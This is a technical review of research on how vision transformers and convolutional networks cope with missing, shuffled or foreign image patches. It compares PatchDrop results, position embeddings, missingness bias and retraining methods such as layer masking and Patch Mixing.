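ResNet-50 dates from 2015, so comparisons with it may reflect the weaknesses of old CNNs more than those of convolution. The broadest later PatchDrop test appears to be in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* by Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), including Naseer. They tested sixteen networks on 5,000 validation images. The images must be fairly easy, since ResNet-50 scored 96.7% on them undamaged. The table shows accuracy at 50% loss for ResNet-50 and the base-sized networks.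 VMamba is a state space model, which scans the patches in four directions and keeps a running summary. MambaVision combines this approach with attention.

| Network | Undamaged | 16-pixel squares | 8-pixel squares | Salient patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 44.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 97.8 | 88.8 | 58.1 | 92.6 |
| ViT-B | 97.5 | 89.2 | 40.0 | 85.3 |
| Swin-B | 97.6 | 93.3 | 88.4 | 93.0 |
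| VMamba-B | 98.0 | 90.9 | 58.3 | 92.7 |
| MambaVision-B | 97.6 | 78.9 | 34.7 | 89.8 |

The collapse of ResNet-50 is easy to reproduce, but the general ranking of transformers above CNNs is not, because ConvNeXt-B came within half a point of ViT-B on the standard test and clearly beat it on the other two. Smaller networks fit that ranking better. With 16-pixel squares, ViT-S scored 85.1% and ConvNeXt-T scored 70.1%.

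ViT-B's drop with 8-pixel squares probably has to do with alignment. Each of its patches now contains four squares, so at 50% loss only about one token in sixteen is intact. Swin and ConvNeXt start from 4-pixel patches, each of which lies wholly inside or outside a black square. Alignment with the first layer doesn't fully explain the results, however, since Swin-B beat ConvNeXt-B by 30 points. Malik and colleagues conclude that state space models are the most robust overall and that Swin is better only under extreme loss. But in their tests with random patches, Swin beat the VMamba of the same size at every level of loss from 10% upwards.

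Plain ViTs also did poorly in another of the paper's tests, which removes some pixels from each square and increases the share removed from one side of the image to the other. VMamba and ConvNeXt were the most robust.

These results weaken the adaptive-attention explanation. ConvNeXt's filters are fixed after training, yet it handles images with half the picture missing almost as well as ViT-B. MambaVision has attention layers but handles them less well than either. Attention may still be one way to discount a black patch, but it is evidently not necessary.

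The masking tests of 2025 and 2026 mostly compare one ViT with another, so they provide little evidence about how ViTs rank against convolutional networks. They show how much training matters when the architecture stays the same. *TdAttenMix* (2025) reran all three PatchDrop variants on DeiT-S and found that a modified form of image mixing during training raised accuracy at every level of patch loss. In *Growing to See* (2026), which tests large ViTs trained without labels, a model trained by one method kept about 75% of its clean accuracy with half the input masked, while the baseline kept about 52%. *CODI* (2026) reports that a new way of training ViTs without labels improves accuracy under random masking, especially when little of the image is left.

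*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) does include CNNs, though it uses simulated obstructions such as snow and rain instead of PatchDrop. It tested CLIP models, which learn by matching pictures to captions. The transformer-based and CNN-based models were about equally accurate when nothing hid the vehicle, and the transformers did better when scattered obstructions covered it. But two transformers with the same architecture and input size also differed from each other, which the study attributes mainly to stronger augmentation and better training data.

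## Tests on trained networks: shuffling patches

A shuffled image still contains every pixel, so a network's errors on it come from the lost arrangement and the new edges where the pieces meet, not from missing content or a black filler. Before ViTs existed, researchers scrambled images to study CNNs and took a high score as a sign of weakness. They reasoned that a network that still recognises a scrambled object must rely on local texture rather than shape. Naseer and colleagues later counted the same ability among the strengths of ViTs.

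### Scrambled images as a test for texture

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a CNN that cannot use the arrangement of an image's parts. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 by 1 filters replace most of the 3 by 3 ones, so that no unit's receptive field is wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. The network scores each of these small regions for every class and averages the scores over the image:

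score(c) = (1/N) Σᵢ w_c · hᵢ

Here hᵢ stands for the features of region i and w_c for the weights of class c. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a region's position in the image doesn't matter.

With 33-pixel regions, the correct class was among BagNet's five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel regions the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. A network can therefore classify most ImageNet images correctly by this measure without information about how the regions are arranged. Some of the features BagNets used were odd. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs tend to hold the fish up.

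Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16, an older CNN, to find out whether ordinary CNNs work in a similar way. They scrambled images with a texture synthesis algorithm rather than cutting them into squares. The algorithm generates a new image with roughly the same local features as the original, but in different places. VGG-16 scored 90.1% on the originals and 79.4% on the scrambled versions (probably top-5 accuracy, judging by how high the scores are), although people find many of the scrambled images very hard to recognize. Brendel and Bethge concluded that VGG-16 relies on the statistics of local features, not on global shape.

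This evidence has two weaknesses. The algorithm matches the hidden features of a CNN, so its images may suit VGG-16 unusually well. It also fails with ResNets, for reasons that Brendel and Bethge said nobody fully understood. They also replaced patches with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effects of replacing each patch add up to the effect of replacing them all, provided the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper networks. The ResNets used in comparisons with ViTs therefore seem to depend more on relations between distant parts than VGG-16 does.

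Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, cut images into squares and shuffled them. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with adversarially trained versions, for which each training image was first changed slightly in a way chosen to make the network fail. The table gives their results on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories. The first column is accuracy on all intact test images. The other columns cover only the images that a network classified correctly when intact, and show how many it still classified correctly after shuffling.

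| ResNet-18 | Intact | 2 by 2 | 4 by 4 | 8 by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.3 | 84.8 | 51.5 | 10.8 |
| Ordinary training, underfitted | 69.0 | 75.6 | 33.4 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial, weakest attack | 79.1 | 78.1 | 35.0 | 8.4 |
| Adversarial, strongest attack | 66.4 | 58.1 | 20.1 | 7.7 |

Zhang and Zhu inferred that adversarial training makes a CNN rely more on shape, which shuffling destroys, and less on texture, which shuffling mostly preserves. They also ran the opposite test, pushing pixel values towards their extremes until little more than contours remained. The network trained against the strongest attack still correctly classified 51.9% of the images it had originally got right, compared with 20.0% for the normally trained network. Together, the two results support their inference much more convincingly than the shuffling result alone.

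Zhang and Zhu trained the underfitted network on clean images, stopping at an accuracy close to that of the adversarially trained networks. It also did much worse than the ordinary network on shuffled images, so part of the difference between the adversarially trained and ordinary networks is associated with lower accuracy. The shuffle test alone would not have been enough to separate this from the effect of adversarial training. On the 8 by 8 grid, all the scores are low and close together, which Zhang and Zhu attribute to a severe loss of information.

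Researchers continued to use shuffling to measure shape bias. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) paired it with cue-conflict images, which give an object of one class the texture of another. It ran the shuffle test on 644 images that all its networks classified correctly, so the networks were compared on the same set.

### DeiT on shuffled images

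Naseer and colleagues had found that ViTs cope with missing patches, and they suspected that position embeddings might be the reason. These embeddings encode where the few visible patches belong, which might let later layers fill in what is missing. Shuffling the patches would show how much the network depends on this information.

Researchers cut the ImageNet validation images into grids of various sizes, shuffled the pieces, and plotted accuracy against the number of pieces. The DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than the CNNs did. The DeiT curves also had a peak at 196 pieces, the number of patches the models were trained on.

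Shuffling 64 pieces harms DeiT more than shuffling 196, even though 196 pieces break the objects into smaller fragments. The seams between pieces can explain this. The borders of an 8 by 8 grid cut through 6 of the 14 columns of ViT patches and 6 of the 14 rows, so only 64 of the 196 tokens, about a third, contain no seam. The borders of a 14 by 14 grid line up with the patch borders, so none of the tokens contain a seam. Moving intact patches therefore does DeiT less harm than damaging them.

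A DeiT trained without position embeddings tolerated shuffling better than the standard model. When the shuffling grid matches the model's patch grid, this tolerance follows from the algebra, since the model makes the same prediction for every order of the patches. The more informative result is that the model still classified ordinary images reasonably well.

Naseer and colleagues also trained the smallest model, DeiT-T, with other patch sizes. They report that smaller patches lowered its accuracy and made it more sensitive to the size of the shuffle grid. This is probably because a smaller patch contains less that is recognisable by itself, so the network has to depend more on how patches fit together.

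They concluded that position embeddings give a ViT little information about the structure of the image and are "not absolutely crucial" for correct classification. They attributed the tolerance of shuffling to the dynamic receptive field, which they had also used to explain PatchDrop. But the results with other patch sizes fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that a 16-pixel patch often contains enough evidence to identify the class, wherever the patch is placed.

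They also concluded that ViTs don't need position embeddings to cope with occlusion, but the shuffling experiment doesn't establish this. Shuffling gives the network false positions, whereas PatchDrop leaves the visible patches in place. A network might ignore false positions and still benefit from correct ones when half the image is blacked out. Running PatchDrop on DeiT models with and without position embeddings would test the claim directly.

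Nor does the tolerance extend to every transformer, as Ren and colleagues' result for Swin showed.

Two tests of shape bias in Naseer and colleagues' paper gave conflicting results. By the standards of the earlier CNN research, DeiT's shuffling curves would mean that it relies on texture even more than a CNN does, but on cue-conflict images DeiT-S chose the shape more often than ResNet-50 did. For Zhang and Zhu's networks, the shuffling test and the tests that remove texture had agreed.

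The results are compatible, because the tests measure different things. A cue-conflict image contains both kinds of evidence, so it tests which one determines the network's answer. Shuffling removes nearly all evidence of overall shape and tests how well the network classifies from local evidence. DeiT may rely more on shape when it is present and still have enough local evidence to classify without it. High accuracy on shuffled images therefore shows that local features are sufficient for many correct answers, but not that the network depends on them when classifying intact photographs. Training matters too, since DeiT models trained on stylised images tolerated shuffling no better than a CNN trained on the same images.

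### Confident predictions on scrambled photographs

Qin and colleagues returned to the older, less flattering interpretation. They tested ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images, and fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes. The models' accuracy remained far above chance under each of the three alterations (shuffling, rotation and infill). In their examples, ViT-B/16 still recognises a keeshond (a grey, thick-furred dog) and a magpie with high confidence. Models trained only on the smaller ImageNet behaved similarly.

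They took this as evidence that ViTs rely on features that a person would not use. The three alterations don't support this equally well, because they damage the image in different ways:

- Shuffling gives the patches false positions and leaves their content alone.
- Rotation leaves each patch in its place but changes its token. About a quarter of the patches get a rotation of 0 degrees and stay as they were.
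- Infill at a replacement rate of 0.25 leaves three-quarters of the image untouched, so a large object may still be visible around the overwritten centre.

A high score after infill is thus much less surprising than a high score after a fine shuffle.

The researchers base their claim about people on how the images look to them. They ran no experiment with human subjects, and their comparison treats human accuracy as if it were close to random guessing. Many of the images are hard to recognise, but a person choosing from a list of classes might well do better than chance. One of the shuffles uses pieces 32 pixels wide from a 384 by 384 image, and in a close-up a piece that size can hold an eye or a beak. A magpie also has distinctive black and white plumage, so a model could identify one from fragments without relying on features that mean nothing to people.

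Qin and colleagues then tested whether the ViT did so well only because its patches don't overlap and the shuffle kept each patch whole. ViT-B/16 scored 84.1% on intact images. Its accuracy fell to 57.8% with shuffled pieces 32 pixels wide (two ViT patches) and to 32.9% with pieces 24 pixels wide (one and a half patches). A comparable CNN scored 9.2%, apparently with the 24-pixel pieces. Qin and colleagues took the drop from 57.8% to 32.9% as a sign that non-overlapping patches explain part of the ViT's confidence on shuffled images.

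But the comparison doesn't isolate alignment. A 384-by-384-pixel image divides into 144 pieces that are 32 pixels wide, or 256 pieces that are 24 pixels wide. The 24-pixel shuffle is therefore both misaligned and finer, and a finer shuffle would probably lower accuracy even if its pieces lined up with the ViT's patches. A run with 16-pixel pieces would help separate the two effects, because that shuffle is finer still (576 pieces) but aligned. If the ViT did better on it than on the 24-pixel pieces, alignment would have to be the reason.

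The curves of Naseer and colleagues include such a comparison, and they peak at the matching grid, which suggests that alignment matters. But their models had a different training recipe and smaller input images, so we can't tell from the peak how many of the 25 points in Qin's experiment are due to alignment.

The misaligned shuffle doesn't make for a fair comparison between the ViT and the CNN either. With 24-pixel pieces, seams cut through one in three columns and one in three rows of ViT patches, so 44% of the tokens contain no seam. In a CNN, overlapping filters soon spread the effect of a seam to neighbouring features. Some of the gap between 32.9% and 9.2% may therefore still come from how a ViT divides the image into patches. The CNN's score also may not be typical of CNNs, since they can learn to tolerate shuffling.

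### What position embeddings contribute

If a network still classifies an image correctly after its patches are shuffled, it didn't need their original positions for that image. The network may still use position, and may need it for other images. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, tested both possibilities by training the same small ViT, with about 22 million weights, using different kinds of position information. The training images came from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Mannes trained each version four times from different random starting points.

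One version had the usual learned position embeddings, and another had sinusoidal ones, which are fixed patterns of sine waves. A third used rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key in every layer by an angle that depends on the patch's location. A fourth had no position information. The last had learned embeddings but received its patches in a new random order at every training step, so no embedding corresponded to a fixed place in the image.

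Besides accuracy on clean images, Mannes measured the share of that accuracy that each version lost when the images were blurred or heavily compressed as JPEG files:

fragility = 1 − (accuracy on altered images / accuracy on clean images)

| Position information | Clean accuracy (%) | Lost to JPEG (%) | Lost to blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 64.1 | 43.5 | 18.4 |
| Sinusoidal | 65.7 | 43.5 | 20.8 |
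| Rotary | 69.0 | 29.9 | 14.7 |
| None | 56.8 | 64.6 | 29.8 |
| Learned, random order in training | 56.0 | 63.0 | 24.3 |

On clean images, the version with learned embeddings was about 7 points more accurate than the one without. Under strong compression the gap more than doubled, with accuracies of roughly 36% and 20%. Position seems to matter more when patch content is less reliable, so Naseer's conclusion may not hold for images of poor quality. The version trained on random orders did about as badly as the one with no position information, so embeddings without a stable meaning were little help.

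The 7-point gap on clean images is much larger than the 1.6 points an earlier study found for ViT-B on the full ImageNet. The models, data and training all differ, so it isn't clear which makes position more valuable here.

Mannes also examined the tokens inside the network. Let Sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity of tokens i and j, which measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction, and Dᵢⱼ the number of horizontal and vertical steps between their places in the grid. The spatial similarity distance correlation (SSDC) is the rank correlation between similarity and closeness, over all pairs of tokens:

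SSDC = ρ({Sᵢⱼ}, {−Dᵢⱼ})

A high value means that tokens from neighbouring places tend to be alike. In a photograph this is partly true anyway, because neighbouring patches often show the same thing. Even an untrained network without position information scored about 0.6. Mannes therefore shuffled the patches of each test image but left the position information in place, so that neighbouring places held unrelated content.

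In the version without position information, SSDC fell to almost zero in every layer, as expected from permutation equivariance. In the versions with learned, sinusoidal or rotary encoding, tokens at neighbouring positions became similar again even though their patches came from different parts of the image. This happened within the first few layers with learned and sinusoidal embeddings, and gradually with rotary encoding. The version trained on random orders behaved like the one without position information.

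So the false positions in a shuffled image visibly change a ViT's tokens. Mannes measured only the tokens in this test, not how often the network still named the right class. Together with the accuracies that Naseer and Qin found, the result suggests that position clearly affects the network's internal representations, but that the content of the patches often determines the predicted class.

In a final experiment, Mannes scaled down the learned embeddings of a trained network. With the embeddings at full strength, SSDC on shuffled images rose by 0.47 in the first layer. At half strength, it rose by only 0.05, and the network lost 60% of its accuracy on altered images, up from 43% at full strength. At a tenth of full strength, the network lost 65%, about the same as the network trained without position information.

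This suggests that spatial structure in the tokens makes a ViT robust, but Mannes notes that weakening the embeddings also changes the strength of the signal, so other explanations remain possible. The study covers one small architecture and two kinds of image damage, and Mannes makes no claim about other distribution shifts.

### Shuffled tokens in vision-language models

Researchers have recently run similar tests on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In a model such as LLaVA, a ViT turns the image into tokens. Another layer converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them along with the question.

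*Beyond Semantics* (2025) shuffled the visual tokens of LLaVA 1.5 just before they entered the language model. Accuracy fell only slightly on four sets of questions, including CV-Bench, its test of spatial reasoning. The paper calls this a "bag-of-tokens" tendency, which recalls the bag of local features in Brendel and Bethge's work.

This test is less like shuffling an image's patches than its name implies, because the ViT processed the whole image in its proper order before the tokens were shuffled. Each token could therefore contain information about its own location and the rest of the picture. Shuffling the image would have removed that information before the ViT could use it. The questions may not have needed much detail either, since accuracy also fell only slightly when the study compressed all the visual tokens into one.

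*Random Wins All* (2026) trained and tested LLaVA models with their visual tokens in random order and reports better results on every benchmark it used. Each token kept the position encoding for its true location, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can do without position information.

Models differ in which component supplies spatial information. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers removed spatial information from the visual tokens and measured the effect on questions about how objects are arranged. This did not consistently lower accuracy for Pixtral. The study infers that Pixtral's language model works out the order of objects with little help from the vision encoder. It considers this the weaker of two mechanisms and a possible reason for Pixtral's low scores on the study's artificial test images.

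## Retraining experiments: is the gap due to architecture, training or the black squares?

Naseer and colleagues found that ResNet-50 performed at chance with half the patches missing, which could be due to its architecture, its training or the black squares left in the image. ResNet-50 is about the same size as DeiT-S, but it is an older design and was trained without DeiT's heavy augmentation. The black squares are also visible patterns and may resemble something the network learned to recognize. Later researchers tried to separate these causes by retraining networks on damaged images, hiding patches from a CNN less conspicuously, and comparing newer networks with similar training.

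### Mazes and crossword puzzles

To study the networks' wrong predictions, Jain and colleagues removed 16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet validation images and counted how often the networks predicted each class. With a random half of the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A ViT-S with the same share of its tokens dropped still predicted the classes about equally often. For one photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing, while ViT-S predicted flatworm or sea slug.

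To measure this drift they used class entropy. If p_c is the share of images that the network assigns to class c, then

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

With 1,000 equally frequent classes, the entropy H is about 6.9. If half of all answers were "maze" and the rest were spread evenly, H would be about 4.1. ResNet-50's entropy fell steeply as more patches turned black, while ViT-S's stayed high.

Lost content can't account for most of this. ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, which usually leaves the object in view. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were only distantly related to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. When ViT-S changed its prediction, the new class was usually related to the old one.

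Heavy augmentation cannot explain the ViT's lead here either, because Jain and colleagues trained both networks with only random crops and horizontal flips, without Mixup or CutMix. The optimiser settings still differed, since they trained ViT-S with a standard scheme for ViTs.

In an appendix, Jain and colleagues gave ViT-S black pixels as well, so that both networks received the same filler. ViT-S still did far better than ResNet-50 on entropy, unchanged predictions and WordNet similarity. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because the networks were similar in size and had the same augmentation and black squares.

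ResNet-50 behaved much as it had with black squares when the researchers filled the patches with the mean colour of the dataset, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel. Blurring the patches did less harm, but it also removes less information, and a person can still roughly guess the class of a fully blurred image. The bias was also weaker with very large patches, as one would expect if the edges of the squares cause much of it. ResNet-18, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 all showed the same bias.

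ViTs that receive black patches aren't immune. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested a ViT-B/16 on medical images. When they blacked out parts of a brain scan away from the tumour, the network's answers shifted towards "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They reduced the bias without retraining the network, by passing its class scores z through a linear correction,

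R(z) = Wz + b

Sridhar and colleagues fitted a matrix W and a vector b so that the network's corrected output for a masked scan would match its output for the intact one. If this simple correction helps, the scores for the masked scan must still contain evidence for the right class. They warn that the correction can overfit when there are many classes, so it may not work as well on ImageNet, where W and b would have about a million entries for 1,000 classes.

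### Training on images with holes

If black squares harm ResNet-50 because they are unfamiliar, training on them should help. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with a random 50% of the patches removed from the training images. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, dropped the tokens for ViT-S, and kept the other settings the same. The retrained ResNet-50 kept its original predictions far more often as patches were removed, while ViT-S hardly changed.

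Convolution therefore doesn't prevent a network from coping with black squares, since ResNet-50 can learn to do so with the same architecture. Its original collapse reflects its training images as much as its filters. However, the retrained network was tested on the same kind of damage it was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show how it would cope with a real object in front of the target.

Jain and colleagues conclude from their ViT-S result that ViTs don't need retraining, but they tested this with dropped tokens, where there is no filler for the model to adapt to. Retraining may still help a ViT that receives black pixels. *MixPro* (2023) reports that its method of mixing training images raised the accuracy of DeiT-S at every level of occlusion in all three variants of PatchDrop. DeiT-S had already trained with CutMix and random erasing, so even a transformer trained with heavy augmentation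 had room to improve.

Jain and colleagues cared about missingness bias mainly because it distorts explanations. LIME, a popular method for explaining a prediction, divides an image into regions and makes many copies (1,000 in this study) with random regions removed. It records the network's score for the original class on each copy and fits a linear model that predicts the score from the regions present. LIME treats a region's weight in that model as its importance. If any set of black squares pushes ResNet-50 towards "maze", the weights partly measure the effect of the squares rather than the importance of the regions they cover.

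The researchers generated LIME explanations with eight filler colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each pair of colours. ResNet-50's explanations agreed barely more than random ones did. The researchers also removed the top-ranked regions and measured how soon the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, removing regions in a random order changed the prediction about as fast as following LIME's ranking. After retraining, following the network's own LIME ranking changed the prediction fastest, as it should. However, these explanations describe the retrained network, which may use different features from the original.

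### Hiding the squares from a CNN

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, left ResNet-50's weights alone and changed how it processes the missing region. Their method, layer masking, passes a mask through the network together with the image. At each convolution it does the following:

1. It sets the hidden values to zero.
2. It fills the hidden cells next to the border with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeats this inwards until the padding is as wide as the filter.
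3. It applies the convolution as usual.
4. It marks an output as visible if at least one value under the filter was visible.

The final averaging step uses only the visible locations. The padding removes the sharp edge between image and black that the filters would otherwise process. The holes also shrink from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, a hole one patch wide closes in the first of the four stages, so no masked locations remain in the later layers.

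The table gives accuracy averaged over all shares of removed patches, from none to all (the area under the accuracy curve). The patches are randomly chosen 16-pixel squares. Grey means the average ImageNet colour.

| Network | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.609 |
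| DenseNet | 0.173 | 0.256 | 0.477 |
| MobileNet-v3 | 0.272 | 0.621 | 0.605 |
| EfficientNet | 0.252 | 0.661 | 0.561 |

Layer masking more than triples the average for the standard ResNet-50, from 0.181 to 0.577, though the weights and the visible part of the picture are the same. Much of the original drop must therefore come from the method of removing patches. Changing black to grey accounts for little of this improvement.

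The padding matters most. Averaged over several mask shapes and orders of removal, accuracy was 0.388 with black, 0.440 with grey and 0.560 with layer masking. When Balasubramanian and Feizi kept the layer-by-layer mask but filled the holes with zeros, accuracy was 0.450, barely better than with grey. This result and the failure of partial convolution both support the idea that the filters react to artificial edges. Partial convolution, a method from image repair, gives extra weight to outputs near the edge of a hole. Its average accuracy for random squares was 0.192, almost as low as with black.

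The order in which patches disappear is another clue. Losing the object ought to do more harm than losing random parts of the picture, but with black squares the standard ResNet-50 averaged 0.340 when the most salient patches went first and only 0.181 when random patches went. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that salient patches tend to lie together and form one blob, while scattered squares look like a maze. With layer masking, losing the object does more harm: the average is 0.484 when salient patches go first and 0.577 when random patches go.

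Training ResNet-50 with a modern recipe and heavy augmentation raised its average with black squares from 0.181 to 0.651, more than layer masking achieved without retraining. Adding layer masking to the retrained network slightly lowered its score, probably because the network already handled plain fillers well and had not been trained with the padding that layer masking uses.

A network can learn to handle missing patches filled with one colour but not another. EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3 were also trained with augmentation that leaves grey areas in the image. EfficientNet averaged 0.661 with grey squares but only 0.252 with black ones, so it would look almost as fragile as the standard ResNet-50 on PatchDrop, which uses black. The modern ResNet-50 did well with both colours.

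Balasubramanian and Feizi report that the standard ResNet-50 remained behind DeiT even with layer masking. With layer masking, ResNet-50 kept over 70% accuracy when half the patches were removed. DeiT-S scored about the same in PatchDrop, but the two figures shouldn't be compared because Balasubramanian and Feizi's test images seem to be easier than the full validation set. When they used another kind of mask and removed the least salient regions first, ResNet-50 with layer masking averaged 0.806, which is higher than its usual accuracy on intact images.

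### Patch Mixing

Making ResNet-50 sturdier narrows the gap but doesn't show how a modern CNN compares with a similarly trained transformer. Lee and colleagues compared ConvNeXt with Swin in two sizes, Tiny and Small. At each size, the two networks match in number of weights and amount of computation, are within a percentage point of each other on ImageNet, and have similar training recipes. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, describe ConvNeXt as very close to the transformers in both training and design.

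Lee and colleagues also retrained all four networks with Patch Mixing, a form of augmentation that builds training images in the same way as their test with out-of-context patches. Unlike the test, it mixes the labels too. If a share r of the squares in image A comes from image B, the new label is

ỹ = (1 − r) y_A + r y_B

The grid is 7 by 7, so each square is 32 pixels wide. If 14 of the 49 squares in a picture of a dog come from a picture of a car, the label becomes 71% dog and 29% car. Label smoothing then moves a little of the weight to all the other classes. The single rectangle that CutMix pastes has far less border than these scattered squares.

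The researchers trained the networks from scratch with the networks' original training scripts. Each time, they chose Mixup, CutMix or Patch Mixing with equal probability and drew r from a beta distribution. They switched off random erasing because combining it with Patch Mixing removed too much of the image and lowered accuracy. The retrained networks therefore differ from the originals both in using Patch Mixing and in not using random erasing. A run with neither would have helped to separate their effects.

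Lee and colleagues' main test inserts out-of-context patches into images. The original ConvNeXt lost far more accuracy than the original Swin, and the gap widened as the share of these patches grew. After training with Patch Mixing, ConvNeXt matched the original Swin, while Swin barely improved. The researchers call the ability to ignore out-of-context patches "patch selectivity". They conclude that Swin has this ability inherently and that ConvNeXt can acquire it.

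When patches were blacked out instead, Patch Mixing again helped ConvNeXt more than Swin. On the 7 by 7 grid, the retrained ConvNeXt beat the original Swin in both sizes. On the 14 by 14 grid, it was the best of the four networks in some cases. Patch Mixing uses no black squares in training, so what ConvNeXt learned from foreign patches carried over to a different filler, unlike EfficientNet's tolerance of grey.

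The benefit of Patch Mixing carried over to shuffled images. The retrained ConvNeXt kept more accuracy than the original on every grid, and led by over 20 points on the finest. The retrained ConvNeXt-T came close to the original Swin-T, and the retrained ConvNeXt-S nearly equalled the original Swin-S. Shuffling was also the only test in which Patch Mixing consistently improved Swin. The training may have helped because its images, like shuffled ones, contain many seams between unrelated squares.

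Swin is not permutation invariant, because its local windows and offset-based attention scores depend on where the patches are. Its original lead on shuffled images therefore can't come from the permutation invariance that ViTs have "out-of-the-box", as Lee and colleagues suggest. Whatever the cause, ConvNeXt can reach about the same accuracy without attention.

### An "incontrovertible difference"

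Lee and colleagues describe their finding as an "incontrovertible difference" between modern ViTs and CNNs when images contain out-of-context information. Their curves for inserted patches do support a large difference between ConvNeXt and Swin as originally trained. They also expected that a network with better patch selectivity would cope better with real obstructions, and here the evidence is mixed. They used three test sets:

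- SMD, the Superimposed Masked Dataset, consists of ImageNet validation images with cut-out objects pasted over 10% to 30% of the picture. The objects, among them drones, popcorn and skateboards, belong to none of the 1,000 classes.
- NVD contains computer-generated scenes with an object in front of the target.
- ROD, the Realistic Occlusion Dataset, contains photographs of more than 40 household objects from 16 classes behind a painted block or piece of cardboard. There are 12 such photographs of each object, with the obstruction in a different place each time.

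The SMD and ImageNet figures are top-1 accuracy. For NVD and ROD, an answer counts as right if the correct class is among the network's top five predictions.

| Network | ImageNet | SMD | NVD | ROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 40.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T, Patch Mixing | 82.1 | 48.9 | 26.1 | 42.6 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 56.5 | 18.4 | 41.9 |
| Swin-T, Patch Mixing | 81.3 | 57.2 | 18.9 | 40.2 |
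| ConvNeXt-S | 83.1 | 49.4 | 21.9 | 48.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S, Patch Mixing | 83.2 | 50.1 | 25.8 | 48.4 |
| Swin-S | 83.2 | 60.4 | 20.5 | 44.3 |
| Swin-S, Patch Mixing | 82.9 | 60.2 | 18.2 | 48.2 |

Swin-T beats ConvNeXt-T by 8.9 points on SMD and 1.5 on ROD, but loses by 7.0 on NVD. Among the Small networks, ConvNeXt wins on both NVD and ROD. These results don't show that transformers handle obstructions better in general.

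The lead on ROD is too small to mean much in any case. With 40 objects there would be about 480 obstructed photographs, so each score would have a standard error of more than two percentage points even if the photographs were independent. The twelve photographs of each object are not independent, which makes the error larger.

Swin's advantage is clearest on SMD, where its lead over ConvNeXt-T grows from 4.8 points at 10% cover to 11.3 points at 30%. Patch Mixing let ConvNeXt catch up with Swin on foreign squares, but on SMD it closes only 1.3 points of the 8.9-point gap. For the Small networks, it closes 0.7 of 11.0 points. So ConvNeXt can learn to ignore square patches almost perfectly and still be much worse than Swin at ignoring a pasted drone. Either patch selectivity, as measured with square patches, is only a small part of what SMD tests, or ConvNeXt learned something specific to squares.

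Lee and colleagues also tried to measure patch selectivity directly. Their method, c-RISE, hides random parts of an image thousands of times and estimates how much each location supports the predicted class in particular. They then add up the importance of the foreign patches, so a lower total means better selectivity.

| Network | 7 by 7 grid | 14 by 14 grid |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.0201 | 0.0198 |
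| ConvNeXt-T, Patch Mixing | 0.0194 | 0.0196 |
| Swin-T | 0.0196 | 0.0197 |
| Swin-T, Patch Mixing | 0.0197 | 0.0198 |

On the coarser grid, ConvNeXt-T's value is about 2.5% higher than Swin-T's. On the finer grid, the difference is 0.0001, and the original ConvNeXt ties with the retrained Swin. These averages come from 500 images and are given without margins of error. The researchers normalise the importance maps with a softmax, which can shrink large differences, so a tiny gap doesn't prove that the networks behave alike. Such a gap is still weak support for a difference that they call incontrovertible. The effect of Patch Mixing on ConvNeXt looks more consistent, since the retrained network had the better value in 17 of the 20 classes shown separately.

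A more basic limit is that Swin is the only transformer in the study, although Lee and colleagues write about ViTs in general. In the PatchDrop tests by Malik and colleagues, Swin-B tolerated missing patches better than the plain ViT-B, which was nearly level with ConvNeXt-B on the standard test. Some of Lee and colleagues' findings may therefore be specific to Swin rather than a property of attention.

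### Equal recipes or best recipes

Researchers disagree about what a fair comparison would be. One approach gives both networks the same training. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) points out that some early studies compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B, which has more than three times as many weights. It compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, after adjusting their training until they scored 76.9% and 76.8% on ImageNet. When the CNN used the transformer's training recipe, the two were about equally robust to adversarial attacks. DeiT-S was still better under distribution shift, and further tests traced this to its attention-like architecture rather than to the other training settings.

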